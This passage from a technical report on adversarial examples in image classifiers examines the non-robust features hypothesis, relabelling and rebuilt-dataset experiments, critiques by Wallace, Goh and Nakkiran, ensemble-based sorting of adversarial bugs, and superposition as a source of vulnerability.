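| Guessing every class equally often | 10.0% | 11.1% |

Restricted ImageNet's classes are very unequal, but guessing the most common label can't explain the network's 64.4% accuracy. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories that went into the dataset, so always answering "dog" would score 58% if each category supplied equally many test pictures. A network could not have learned to do this from the fixed-shift training set, in which all the dogs have another class's label. If it had learned only which label was most common, it would have answered with that other class and scored 10% at best.

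In the random-target version, about one CIFAR-10 picture in ten keeps its correct label by chance, but this doesn't explain the result. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) repeated the experiment with a different network and chose each target at random from the nine wrong classes. The fresh network scored 77.1%. With the fixed shift it scored 42.8%, close to the original result.

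The fixed-shift network's training data contained two conflicting patterns. Pictures labelled "frog" showed dogs, but they also carried perturbations towards "frog". To measure which pattern influenced the network more, Ilyas and colleagues scored it against both the correct labels and the shifted ones, which counted "frog" as the right answer for a dog. It gave the correct label for 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so the perturbations had more influence than the visible contents.

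The control experiment used attacks built against an adversarially trained network. Attacks within the budget rarely change such a network's answer, so the perturbations should carry few non-robust features. A new network trained on these pictures gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, because it had mostly learned from what the pictures showed.

Engstrom and colleagues use these results to reject one account of adversarial examples, "World 1". In World 1, a network gives a large weight to a quantity unrelated to the classes in ordinary pictures, and an attacker only has to nudge that quantity. A new network trained on the attacked pictures would learn to use the same quantity and fail on ordinary pictures. Since the new networks succeeded, at least some of the perturbations must alter features that help to classify pictures the first network never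 saw. Engstrom and colleagues add that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples arise from such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some from which a second network learns nothing useful.

### Rebuilding the dataset from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether removing non-robust features from the training pictures makes an ordinarily trained network harder to attack, as it should if those features make networks vulnerable. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so they used a network trained to resist attacks to select which features to keep.

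The last layer of a network computes its answer from a list of numbers supplied by the layer before. Those numbers are the features that the network uses. For each training picture $x$, Ilyas and colleagues recorded the hardened network's list, $g(x)$. They then took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps to bring its list as close as possible to $g(x)$:

$$\min_{x_r}\ \| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2 .$$

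The result, $x_r$, received the label of $x$. The researchers had picked the starting picture without regard to that label, so any other features left over from it should not help predict the label. This assumes that the adjustment does not disturb features outside the list, an assumption they could not check directly.

They then trained new networks on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. For comparison, they rebuilt a second dataset from the features of an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, first unaltered and then under attack with two budgets, measured as straight-line distances.

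| Training | Unaltered | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, rebuilt from hardened network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, rebuilt from ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered this accuracy by no more than two points, so a weak attack does not explain the improvement. The dataset rebuilt from an ordinary network gave no such protection, so the rebuilding procedure alone was not enough. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no component of standard training can fully explain the vulnerability, because the same components produced a much more robust network once the data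 changed.

The new network was still far less robust than the hardened one, partly because the rebuilt pictures differ from real ones. At the smaller budget, the new network scored 62.49% on test pictures rebuilt the same way and about 48% on real ones.

The fall in accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 95.25% to 85.40%, is rather poor evidence of how much the lost non-robust features are worth. Accuracy also fell to 87.68% with the dataset rebuilt from an ordinary network, which kept those features, so most of the loss could come from the rebuilding. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of features in the data affects robustness, but the relabelling test measures the value of non-robust features more directly.

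### Wallace's objection that the first network leaks its knowledge

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures from wrongly labelled ones even without the perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label all 50,000 training pictures. He then threw away every picture it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered pictures with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

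In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy and then had it label photographs of clothes. The labels were nonsense, such as an "8" for a dress. Yet a new network trained only on the mislabelled clothes could read handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy.

Wallace attributes the result to distillation, the training of one network on another's answers. A trained network's mistakes depend on the features it has learned, so a second network that learns to reproduce the mistakes partly recovers those features. On this view, the relabelling test is one more case of learning from a network's errors, and its perturbations are just a way to produce those errors.

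Engstrom and colleagues accept that something like distillation occurs but deny that it counts against their view. The second network can have a different design from the first, so it cannot simply be copying the first network's parameters. It must be learning features from the first network, and if those features failed on new pictures, the second network would fail too. They suggest that the mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures work in the same way. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network will learn from this that green suggests a frog, a crude rule that still helps on the test set.

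The reply seems right but limited. The strongest support for Wallace's side comes from a small example. He scattered 32 points at random over a square, randomly gave each one of two labels, and trained a small network until it classified them all correctly. He then attacked the points and trained a second network on the attacked points with their wrong labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Coin tosses would do that well only about 1% of the time, so this looks like a pass, even though the labels followed no rule.

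The second network could recover those labels because Wallace scored it on the same points that the first had memorised. On new points with random labels, no network would get more than half right on average. Ilyas and colleagues scored their new networks on test pictures that neither the first network nor the new ones had trained on, so memorised accidents could not have helped. Anyone who runs the relabelling test should therefore set aside the final test data before training either network.

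Wallace's experiments still limit what passing the relabelling test shows. The photographs of clothes contained no digits, so everything the second network learned about digits came from the first network's labels. In the relabelling test, too, the second network learns about the world through the first. Its success confirms that the first network learned something predictive, but it is not an independent observation of the pattern. A new network trained on newly collected pictures would provide one.

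### Goh's check for leaking robust features

The example with cats and dogs showed that an attack towards random targets could add weak traces of robust features to the training set. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether this happens with CIFAR-10. He took ten features from a linear classifier, one for each class, and proved that they were robust to any change within a Euclidean distance of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only those ten features.

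With random targets, this classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures, well above the 10% expected from guessing. With the fixed shift, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, as expected if the robust features were associated with the wrong labels. Goh concluded that the random-target results need caution but the fixed-shift results are more reliable.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the 88% is the result for Restricted ImageNet. The comparable figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leak could explain more of the result than he suggests. It could explain even more if features more complicated than his ten linear ones also leaked. But he checked robustness only up to a distance of 0.25, and the attack had a budget of 0.5, so some of his features may not have been robust to the attack.

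The control experiment with a hardened network suggests a leak of similar size. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked that network towards random targets, a fresh network trained on the resulting images scored 25.2%. Engstrom and colleagues agree that leakage is a valid concern and say it was one of their main reasons for designing the fixed-shift version.

A network may fail the fixed-shift test even when the perturbations carry information. In the replication by Kumano and colleagues, attacks that limited the change to each pixel gave 89.1% accuracy on handwritten digits with random targets but only 10.3% with the fixed shift. Leakage could explain the difference. The fresh network could also have learned to match the visible digits to the shifted labels because the digits were easier to learn than the perturbations. A pass with the fixed shift is therefore much more informative than a failure.

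### Ensembles and containments

Even if only non-robust features can pass the fixed-shift test, those features may differ in kind. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes two ways to build them. An ensemble combines many features, each fragile and nearly useless, into a useful one. A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one.

Both can be linear features, meaning weighted sums of the input values. For these, Goh derives a simple formula for usefulness under attack:

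$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\;-\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The first term on the right is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is how much of it an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can remove. Here $a$ is the list of weights, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the typical size of the weighted sum, used to rescale the feature to variance one. If the budget limits the change to each input value, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A feature is fragile when its weights are large compared with the variation they produce on real data.

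The 10,000 weak coordinates form an ensemble. In a smaller ensemble of 100 coordinates, each with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1, the sign of the average is right 84.1% of the time, but only 15.9% if an attacker can shift each coordinate by 0.2.

As an example of containment, let one coordinate $r$ always equal the label $y$, let a second coordinate $u$ be pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and let the feature be $f = r + 10u$. The term $10u$ has standard deviation 1, so the sign of $f$ is also right 84.1% of the time. An attacker with the same budget of 0.2 can move $r$ by 0.2 and $10u$ by 2. This shifts the mean of $f$ from $y$ to $-1.2y$ and reduces accuracy to 11.5%.

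| | Ensemble | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered data | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 15.9% | 11.5% |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness under attack | −0.71 | −0.85 |
| Accuracy after fixed-shift relabelling | 84.1% | 0% |

The definitions of useful and non-robust features classify the ensemble and the containment case the same way, but the information comes from different places. Each of the ensemble's 100 coordinates carries a little, whereas in the containment case the robust coordinate carries all of it and the fragile one only makes the attack possible.

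The fixed-shift test separates them. With two classes, the shift swaps the labels, so each example's new label is $t=-y$. In the ensemble, the attack changes the mean of every coordinate from $0.1y$ to $0.1y+0.2t$, which equals $0.1t$. The coordinates now relate to the new labels as they did to the correct ones, so a new classifier learns the same rule as before and scores 84.1% on unaltered data.

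In the containment, $r$ goes from $y$ to $y+0.2t=-0.8t$, so it predicts the new label perfectly but with the sign reversed. A new classifier that relies on $r$ will therefore get everything wrong on unaltered data, while one that relies on $u$ alone would do no better than chance, since $u$ is noise in that data. Engstrom and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that containments cannot explain their results.

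Their argument assumes that the fresh network can give separate weights to the two coordinates. If its design forced it to use only the sum $r+10u$, it would pass the test, because the attack pushes that sum towards the target. Two networks of similar design might well combine the same components in the same way. Goh was surprised that the experiment could distinguish ensembles from containments when the definitions could not, and he left finding a better definition as an open problem.

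Goh also looked for useful but fragile features in real pictures, using the task of telling frogs from trucks in CIFAR-10. He broke the pictures down into independent patterns, from broad patches of colour to fine detail. The fine patterns were less robust and less useful than the broad ones, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile. He could construct such features only by combining patterns.

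Buckner likens containments to "grue". Predictions that emeralds are grue have succeeded so far only because emeralds are green, and they will fail after the date when the definition switches to blue. Similarly, a containment succeeds on ordinary data because of its robust part, and its other part causes errors when an attacker changes the conditions. In both cases, the sensible response is to separate the two parts and keep the one responsible for the success. No single part of an ensemble is responsible for its success, because its information is spread over all its members. If any non-robust features deserve a scientist's attention, ensembles are the better candidates.

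### When learning from perturbations provably works

The experiments do not explain how a faint perturbation of one picture could contain enough information about a class for a network to learn that class. Kumano and colleagues gave the first mathematical account in February 2024, for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. They assumed that the training pictures are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two (the sum of the products of their corresponding values) is close to zero.

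Under these conditions, a network trained for long enough classifies a new picture $z$ by the sign of

$$F(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k\, y_k\,\langle x_k, z\rangle ,$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the $N$ training pictures and their labels, $\lambda_k$ are positive weights and $\langle x_k,z\rangle$ is the inner product. In effect, every training picture votes for its own label, with a strength that depends on its similarity to $z$. The best attack on this rule adds to a picture the perturbation

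$$\delta_n=\varepsilon\, t_n\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|},$$

where $t_n$ is the target label. The perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training pictures, added for one target and subtracted for the other. It looks like noise because it superimposes thousands of pictures, but nearly orthogonal pictures do not cancel out, so it retains information about all of them.

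A second network trained on the relabelled pictures then classifies $z$ by the sign of

$$G(z)=\frac{\sum_n \mu_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\mu_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\left\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|},$$

with new positive weights $\mu_n$. The first term comes from the visible pictures with their new labels, and the second from the perturbations. The second always has the same sign as $F(z)$, so whenever it is the larger, the second network agrees with the first.

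With random targets, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a new picture that slightly resembles all the training pictures, the first term grows no faster than $d/N$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $N$ is the number of training pictures, while the second grows as $d/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 training pictures, the second term, which comes from the perturbations, is larger by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. But if a new picture closely matches a few training pictures and has little in common with the rest, the wrong labels of those few can determine the answer.

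The assumptions are severe. To keep the attacked pictures nearly orthogonal, the budget must shrink as the dataset grows. For 50,000 pictures, it must be more than 200 times smaller than the customary scale, again ignoring constants. Later the same year, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed most of these restrictions. It allows any data and any budget, provided that the network's one hidden layer is wide enough.

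The second network provably gives a new picture the same label as the first if simplified versions of the two networks agree about the picture and it lies far enough from the decision boundary of each. The distance conditions are easier to satisfy when pictures have more input values. A larger perturbation budget, more training pictures and longer training also help, but none of them is sufficient alone.

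A wide enough network is easy to analyse because its parameters hardly move during training. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that the deep networks in the experiments don't usually behave this way. Their proof covers perturbations built from the training images, whereas deep networks also extract higher-level features, which attacks presumably exploit. The theorems in their main text also assume random targets. The proof in the first paper requires an extra assumption to handle flipped labels, while the second paper includes a more general theorem that allows any targets.

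These theorems establish that the second network agrees with the first, which is different from being correct. In one experiment in the first paper by Kumano and colleagues, the "pictures" in the original dataset were random noise with 10,000 values each, and their labels were also random. The researchers trained a network on this dataset, attacked 10,000 fresh samples of noise towards random targets, and trained a second network on the attacked noise. The second network gave the original dataset's labels with 99% accuracy, although it had never seen that dataset. Without the perturbations it scored 50%. As in Wallace's example with 32 points, the perturbations had transmitted what the first network had memorised, and the original data contained no regularity.

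The theory also does not explain why the first network would learn fragile features when robust ones are available. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse a model in which the data contain both kinds of feature. They prove that ordinary training mainly teaches the network the fragile kind, and that adversarial training strengthens the robust kind. Because they assume that both kinds exist, their proof cannot show that the fragile features in real photographs are more than artefacts.

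### What a pass establishes

Passing the fixed-shift version on test data that neither network has seen shows that the perturbations carry information about the correct labels. The attack must therefore exploit more than faults peculiar to the first network or accidents of its training sample. In this report's terms, the first network relies on at least some useful features that are non-robust at the chosen budget.

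Failing such a test is much weaker evidence than passing it. Kumano and colleagues also placed perturbations on random noise instead of photographs, which removes any visible objects that might help or mislead the second network. With handwritten digits, the second network scored between 27.9% and 33.2%, depending on the type of attack. With CIFAR-10 it scored about 10%, no better than guessing. Yet perturbations of CIFAR-10 photographs passed even the fixed-shift test, so the failure on noise can't mean that CIFAR-10 attacks carry no information. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike real photographs for the network to learn features that work on them.

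Passing the test also does not show where the information comes from. The calculation for the ensemble of 100 also applies to the cats and dogs photographed with two cameras. An attack that shifts each coordinate by 0.04 changes that coordinate's mean from $0.02y$ to $0.02t$. After fixed-shift relabelling, a fresh network would therefore score 97.7% on new pictures from the old cameras, whether the differences came from the fur, the cameras' noise or both. Only pictures from the third camera would distinguish these cases.

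Ilyas and colleagues also tested their fresh networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of test pictures that other researchers collected later. Accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for the fixed shift. The fixed-shift accuracy was almost the same as on the original test set, so the features do not depend on peculiarities of that set. But CIFAR-10.1's collectors imitated the way CIFAR-10 was made, so both sets could contain the same artefact of that process. A more demanding check would also use pictures taken with a different instrument. This is especially important for medical images, because a scanner may leave its own pattern in every picture.

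## Separating patterns in the data from faults of one network

An attack that passes the relabelling test must exploit a pattern in the data. The same network may also be vulnerable to attacks that exploit only its own faults, and anyone using adversarial examples to learn about the world has to exclude those.

### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran built such attacks on purpose. He suspected that projected gradient descent adds features of the target class as a side effect. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, for example, so an attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "aeroplane" may make it bluer, which would affect other networks too. To avoid this, he trained ten more networks of the same design from new random starts and searched for changes that would mislead the attacked network but not the other ten. The search lowers

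$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $f$ is the attacked network, $f_i$ are the other ten, $t$ is the target label and $y$ the correct one. The first term pulls the attacked network towards the target, while the sum keeps the others at the correct answer.

The table compares this method with the standard attack on CIFAR-10 under two limits. The first lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The second lets the whole image change by a straight-line distance of up to 2.5, five times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed. The last two columns give the results of the fixed-shift relabelling test, scored against the correct labels and the shifted ones.

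| Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools a new network | Relabelling test, correct label | Relabelling test, shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, distance 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, distance 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks almost always fooled the network they were designed for but almost never fooled a newly trained one. A new network trained on the relabelled pictures learned little beyond matching what they visibly showed to the shifted labels.

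The relabelling test could have failed even if the perturbations carried plenty of information, because the search can also strengthen features of the correct class. The fixed shift would then teach the fresh network to attach those features to the wrong label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, also ran the test with random targets, where the correct class gives no useful hint about the label. Training on standard attacks gave 62.0% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and training on attacks built by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This supports Nakkiran's conclusion that his perturbations carry almost no information about the target class.

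### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which vulnerability cannot come from fragile features. Every picture is an all-black or all-white square, with pixel values of $-1$ or $1$ plus random noise of up to 0.1, and one picture in ten has the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can still tell black from white when an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

He trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, on 10,000 of these squares. After one pass through them, the network was robust. Once it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. To reproduce the wrong labels, it had to give opposite answers to nearly identical squares, so its output had to change sharply with tiny changes in the input. Retraining on the same labels would presumably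 produce another fragile network, though different changes might flip its answers.

Nakkiran claims that the squares have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. He does not use Ilyas and colleagues' definition here because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For example, changing a robust feature's values only where no data lie gives a feature that predicts just as well but fails under attack.

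Engstrom and colleagues accept both results, since they argued only that fixing faults will not be enough to remove adversarial examples. They also deny having claimed that the dataset alone is responsible, since some features in the data might be learnable only by certain kinds of network. In their view, Nakkiran's attacks even strengthen the link between transfer and predictive features, because a new network learned no predictive features from the attacks that failed to transfer.

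The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. For someone judging a pattern, the important result is that both kinds of attack exist for the same network and the same pictures, so each attack has to be judged separately.

### Sorting attacks with a group of networks

Crawford and colleagues turn the link with transfer into a measurement. They use a group of networks, which machine learning researchers call an ensemble (unrelated to Goh's ensembles of features). The procedure is as follows:

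1. Train the network to be attacked.
2. Train four more networks of the same design in the same way, each from a different random start.
3. Attack the first network with 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards a chosen label, and keep only the attacks that change its answer.
4. Average the four networks' probabilities for each class, once for the original picture and once for the changed one.
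5. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.
6. Divide by the average distance between two ordinary pictures, one from the original class and one from the target class.

The usual formula for the distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$, with midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$, is

$$D(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}}.$$

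A score of 1 means the attack changed the group's output as much as replacing the picture with an ordinary one of the target class would. A score near 0 means the output hardly changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such an attack an adversarial bug. They report the share of attacks that score below each of three cut-offs, and the table shows the results for the strictest and loosest. All figures are for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50, a 50-layer network.

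| Training | Budget per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1 | 79.1% | 0.5% | 27.8% |
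| Sharpness-aware | 3 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 8 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With an ordinary network, up to 64.3% of the successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs, but at a budget of 8 almost none were. The pattern was similar for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at a budget of 3 to 1.2% at a budget of 16.

These shares describe only the weaknesses the attack found. Faults that exist at a budget of 1 still exist at a budget of 8, because any change possible within the smaller budget is also possible within the larger one. At a budget of 8, Nakkiran's method found a fault for nearly every picture, while the standard attack used almost none. Crawford and colleagues suggest that gradient-based attacks favour predictive features because those features had the most influence on the network's loss during training.

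The cut-offs are also strict. Suppose there are only two classes and the group gives ordinary pictures a 98% probability of belonging to their own class. An attack that lowers this to 95% scores about 0.08, and one that lowers it to 60% scores about 0.46. The second score is well outside the range for bugs, although the group still gives the correct answer. The remaining share is therefore not the same as the share of attacks that transfer. Crawford and colleagues expect the two types to lie on a continuum.

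Results for sharpness-aware training suggest that the distinction is more than a matter of labelling. This method, which seeks parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters shift slightly, greatly reduced the share of bugs at small budgets. But the smallest change that would alter the predictive features was still about 0.013 per pixel on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), the same as for an ordinary network. After adversarial training, it was 0.051. So sharpness-aware training seems to remove faults while leaving the network's features as fragile as before.

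The measure also helps explain why networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt pictures remain less robust than hardened ones. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network was only 2.0% accurate against attacks with a budget of 8, compared with 61.6% for the hardened one. Bugs made up less than 10% of the successful attacks, so the network had probably still learned non-robust features from pictures meant to exclude them.

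Anyone who cannot train five networks can instead check, with less computation, whether adversarial examples keep the attack's target label after being randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured. Developers often train classifiers on copies of pictures changed in these ways, which should favour features that survive the changes. When Crawford and colleagues applied the same changes to standard adversarial examples, 95.1% kept the target label. Only 3.9% of examples made by Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. The check works only if the network's training included such changes, and the result depends on how strong the changes are.

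The main assumption behind the group measure is that networks trained from different random starts share the features they learned from the data but not their faults. Crawford and colleagues note that the networks may not share these features where performance varies a lot between training runs. The networks may also share faults. If five networks had the same weakness for the same reason, an attack on one could score highly without altering anything that predicts the label.

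### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is one way that could happen. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. ResNet18, for example, has to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using a list of 512 numbers, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network in superposition stores more features than that by letting their directions overlap. This usually causes little trouble, because few features are present in any one input.

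Suppose a network has to store three features in only two numbers. Each feature measures the evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The directions come from an example by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=(0,1),\qquad v_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)\approx(0.71,\,0.71).$$

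The network multiplies each direction by the evidence for its class and stores the sum $h$. It reads a feature back by taking the inner product of $h$ with that feature's direction, and it outputs the class with the highest reading. If the evidence is 1 for class 1, 0 for class 2 and 0.8 for class 3, then $h\approx(1.57,\,0.57)$. An attacker raises the evidence for class 2 from 0 to 0.2.

| | Evidence before | Reading before | Evidence after | Reading after |
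|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1.0 | 1.57 | 1.0 | 1.57 |
| Class 2 | 0.0 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Class 3 | 0.8 | 1.51 | 0.8 | 1.65 |

The network's answer changes from class 1 to class 3, although class 1 still has the most evidence and the attacker did not change the evidence for either class. The push along $v_2$ raised the reading for class 3 by $0.2\times0.71\approx0.14$ because $v_2$ overlaps with the direction for class 3. If the network had three numbers instead of two, it could place all three directions at right angles to one another. Each reading would then equal the evidence for its class, and this attack would fail.

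The disturbance from one feature is small, but the disturbances from many features can add up, as the shifts to the 10,000 weak coordinates did. Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations look like noise because the attack acts on many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

For an attack that should move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, Stevinson and colleagues show that the most damaging change to the evidence for class $i$ is proportional to

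$$v_i\cdot(v_k-v_j).$$

From class 1 to class 3, this gives $-0.29$, $0.71$ and $0.29$ for the three features. The largest change falls on class 2, which is neither the correct class nor the target.

The formula may also explain why attacks transfer between some networks and not others. Suppose a second network stores the third feature along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ instead. It gives the same correct answer before the attack, but the extra evidence for class 2 now lowers the reading for class 3 to 1.37, and the attack fails. If the second network's directions were the first network's three directions rotated together, the overlaps would be unchanged and the attack would work just as well.

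### Experiments with toy networks

Researchers can measure superposition exactly in small networks trained to compress known features through a narrow layer and then recover them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis used networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions to test whether packing in more features makes a network more vulnerable to attack, and whether training against attacks reduces the packing. When they made features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features lined up in opposite pairs. When they trained the networks on attacked inputs, the number of features per dimension fell. Some of the networks trained this way were more robust than would be expected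 from that number alone, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task like the worked example, with up to 90 classes. Projected gradient descent found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same direction as their formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random directions scored about 0). When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 75.8% with four classes and 11.1% with eight.

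They then varied how often features occurred together in the training data. Networks trained on unrelated features arranged them differently from run to run, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When a single cyclic pattern linked all the features, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

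*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with non-robust features. In a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, leaving it fewer features to represent. But "non-robust" here meant only that a feature's amplitude was 30 times smaller than that of the strong features, so the result is not very surprising.

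### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the features in a real classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild each layer's activity from only a few of them. Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ResNet18 with three versions hardened against adversarial attacks, all trained on ImageNet. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activity, as one would expect if it contained less superposition. Adversarial examples also activated more dictionary features than ordinary pictures did, with an average of 351 compared with 126 in the last stage.

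The second result fits the idea that attacks exploit many overlapping features, but it could also arise because an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures needs more directions to describe any unusual activity. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could show only that robustness affects their indirect measure of it, not that superposition makes the network vulnerable.

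Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase superposition. They used autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features. In small networks with two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled this number, while with ten classes it reduced it by up to 60%. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. They conclude that adversarially trained networks add features when they have spare capacity and drop them when they do not. This may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, because the 1,000 classes of ImageNet take up more of a ResNet18's capacity than the ten of CIFAR-10. The findings do count against the simple view that a network becomes robust by reducing superposition. Bereska and colleagues warn that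 their counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and are suitable only for comparisons.

Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer, where each class has a known direction, so they did not need autoencoders. They made CIFAR-10 classifiers pass their information through a layer of two to ten numbers, then compared the attack's effect on uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 with two numbers and 0.16 with ten. In networks without a forced bottleneck, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as stronger regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) compressed the activity into fewer effective dimensions.

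In one control, Stevinson and colleagues widened the last layer from two numbers to ten. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. They use the comparison to argue that low capacity is not what makes the networks vulnerable. It also shows a limit of the superposition explanation, because giving every class its own dimension in the last layer did little to protect the networks. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

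### Genuine features that a network confuses

If an attack works through superposition, its success is not evidence against the features involved. In the worked example, all three features are genuine evidence for their classes. More evidence for class 2 produces the answer "class 3" entirely because of how the network stores what it has learned, though a researcher who saw this error might infer that the network had learned a spurious clue. A wider network could keep the same features without confusing them.

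Superposition also makes transfer weaker evidence, because networks trained from different random starts may share a fault if the training data push them all towards the same arrangement of features. The same attack may fool two networks that both store "cat" close to "dog", and Crawford and colleagues' measure would then count the attack as exploiting the data. In a sense it does, because the data shaped the arrangement, but the perturbation need not contain anything typical of the target class.

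The relabelling test is more informative in such cases. In the attack from class 1 to class 3, most of the change affects class 2, and a fresh network that learned to associate this change with class 3 would make mistakes on ordinary inputs. But the attack also raises the evidence for class 3, and a fresh network could learn something true from that. Gorton and Lewis similarly explain the test's success by proposing that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. If so, passing the test still requires that some of what the attack changes actually predicts the label.

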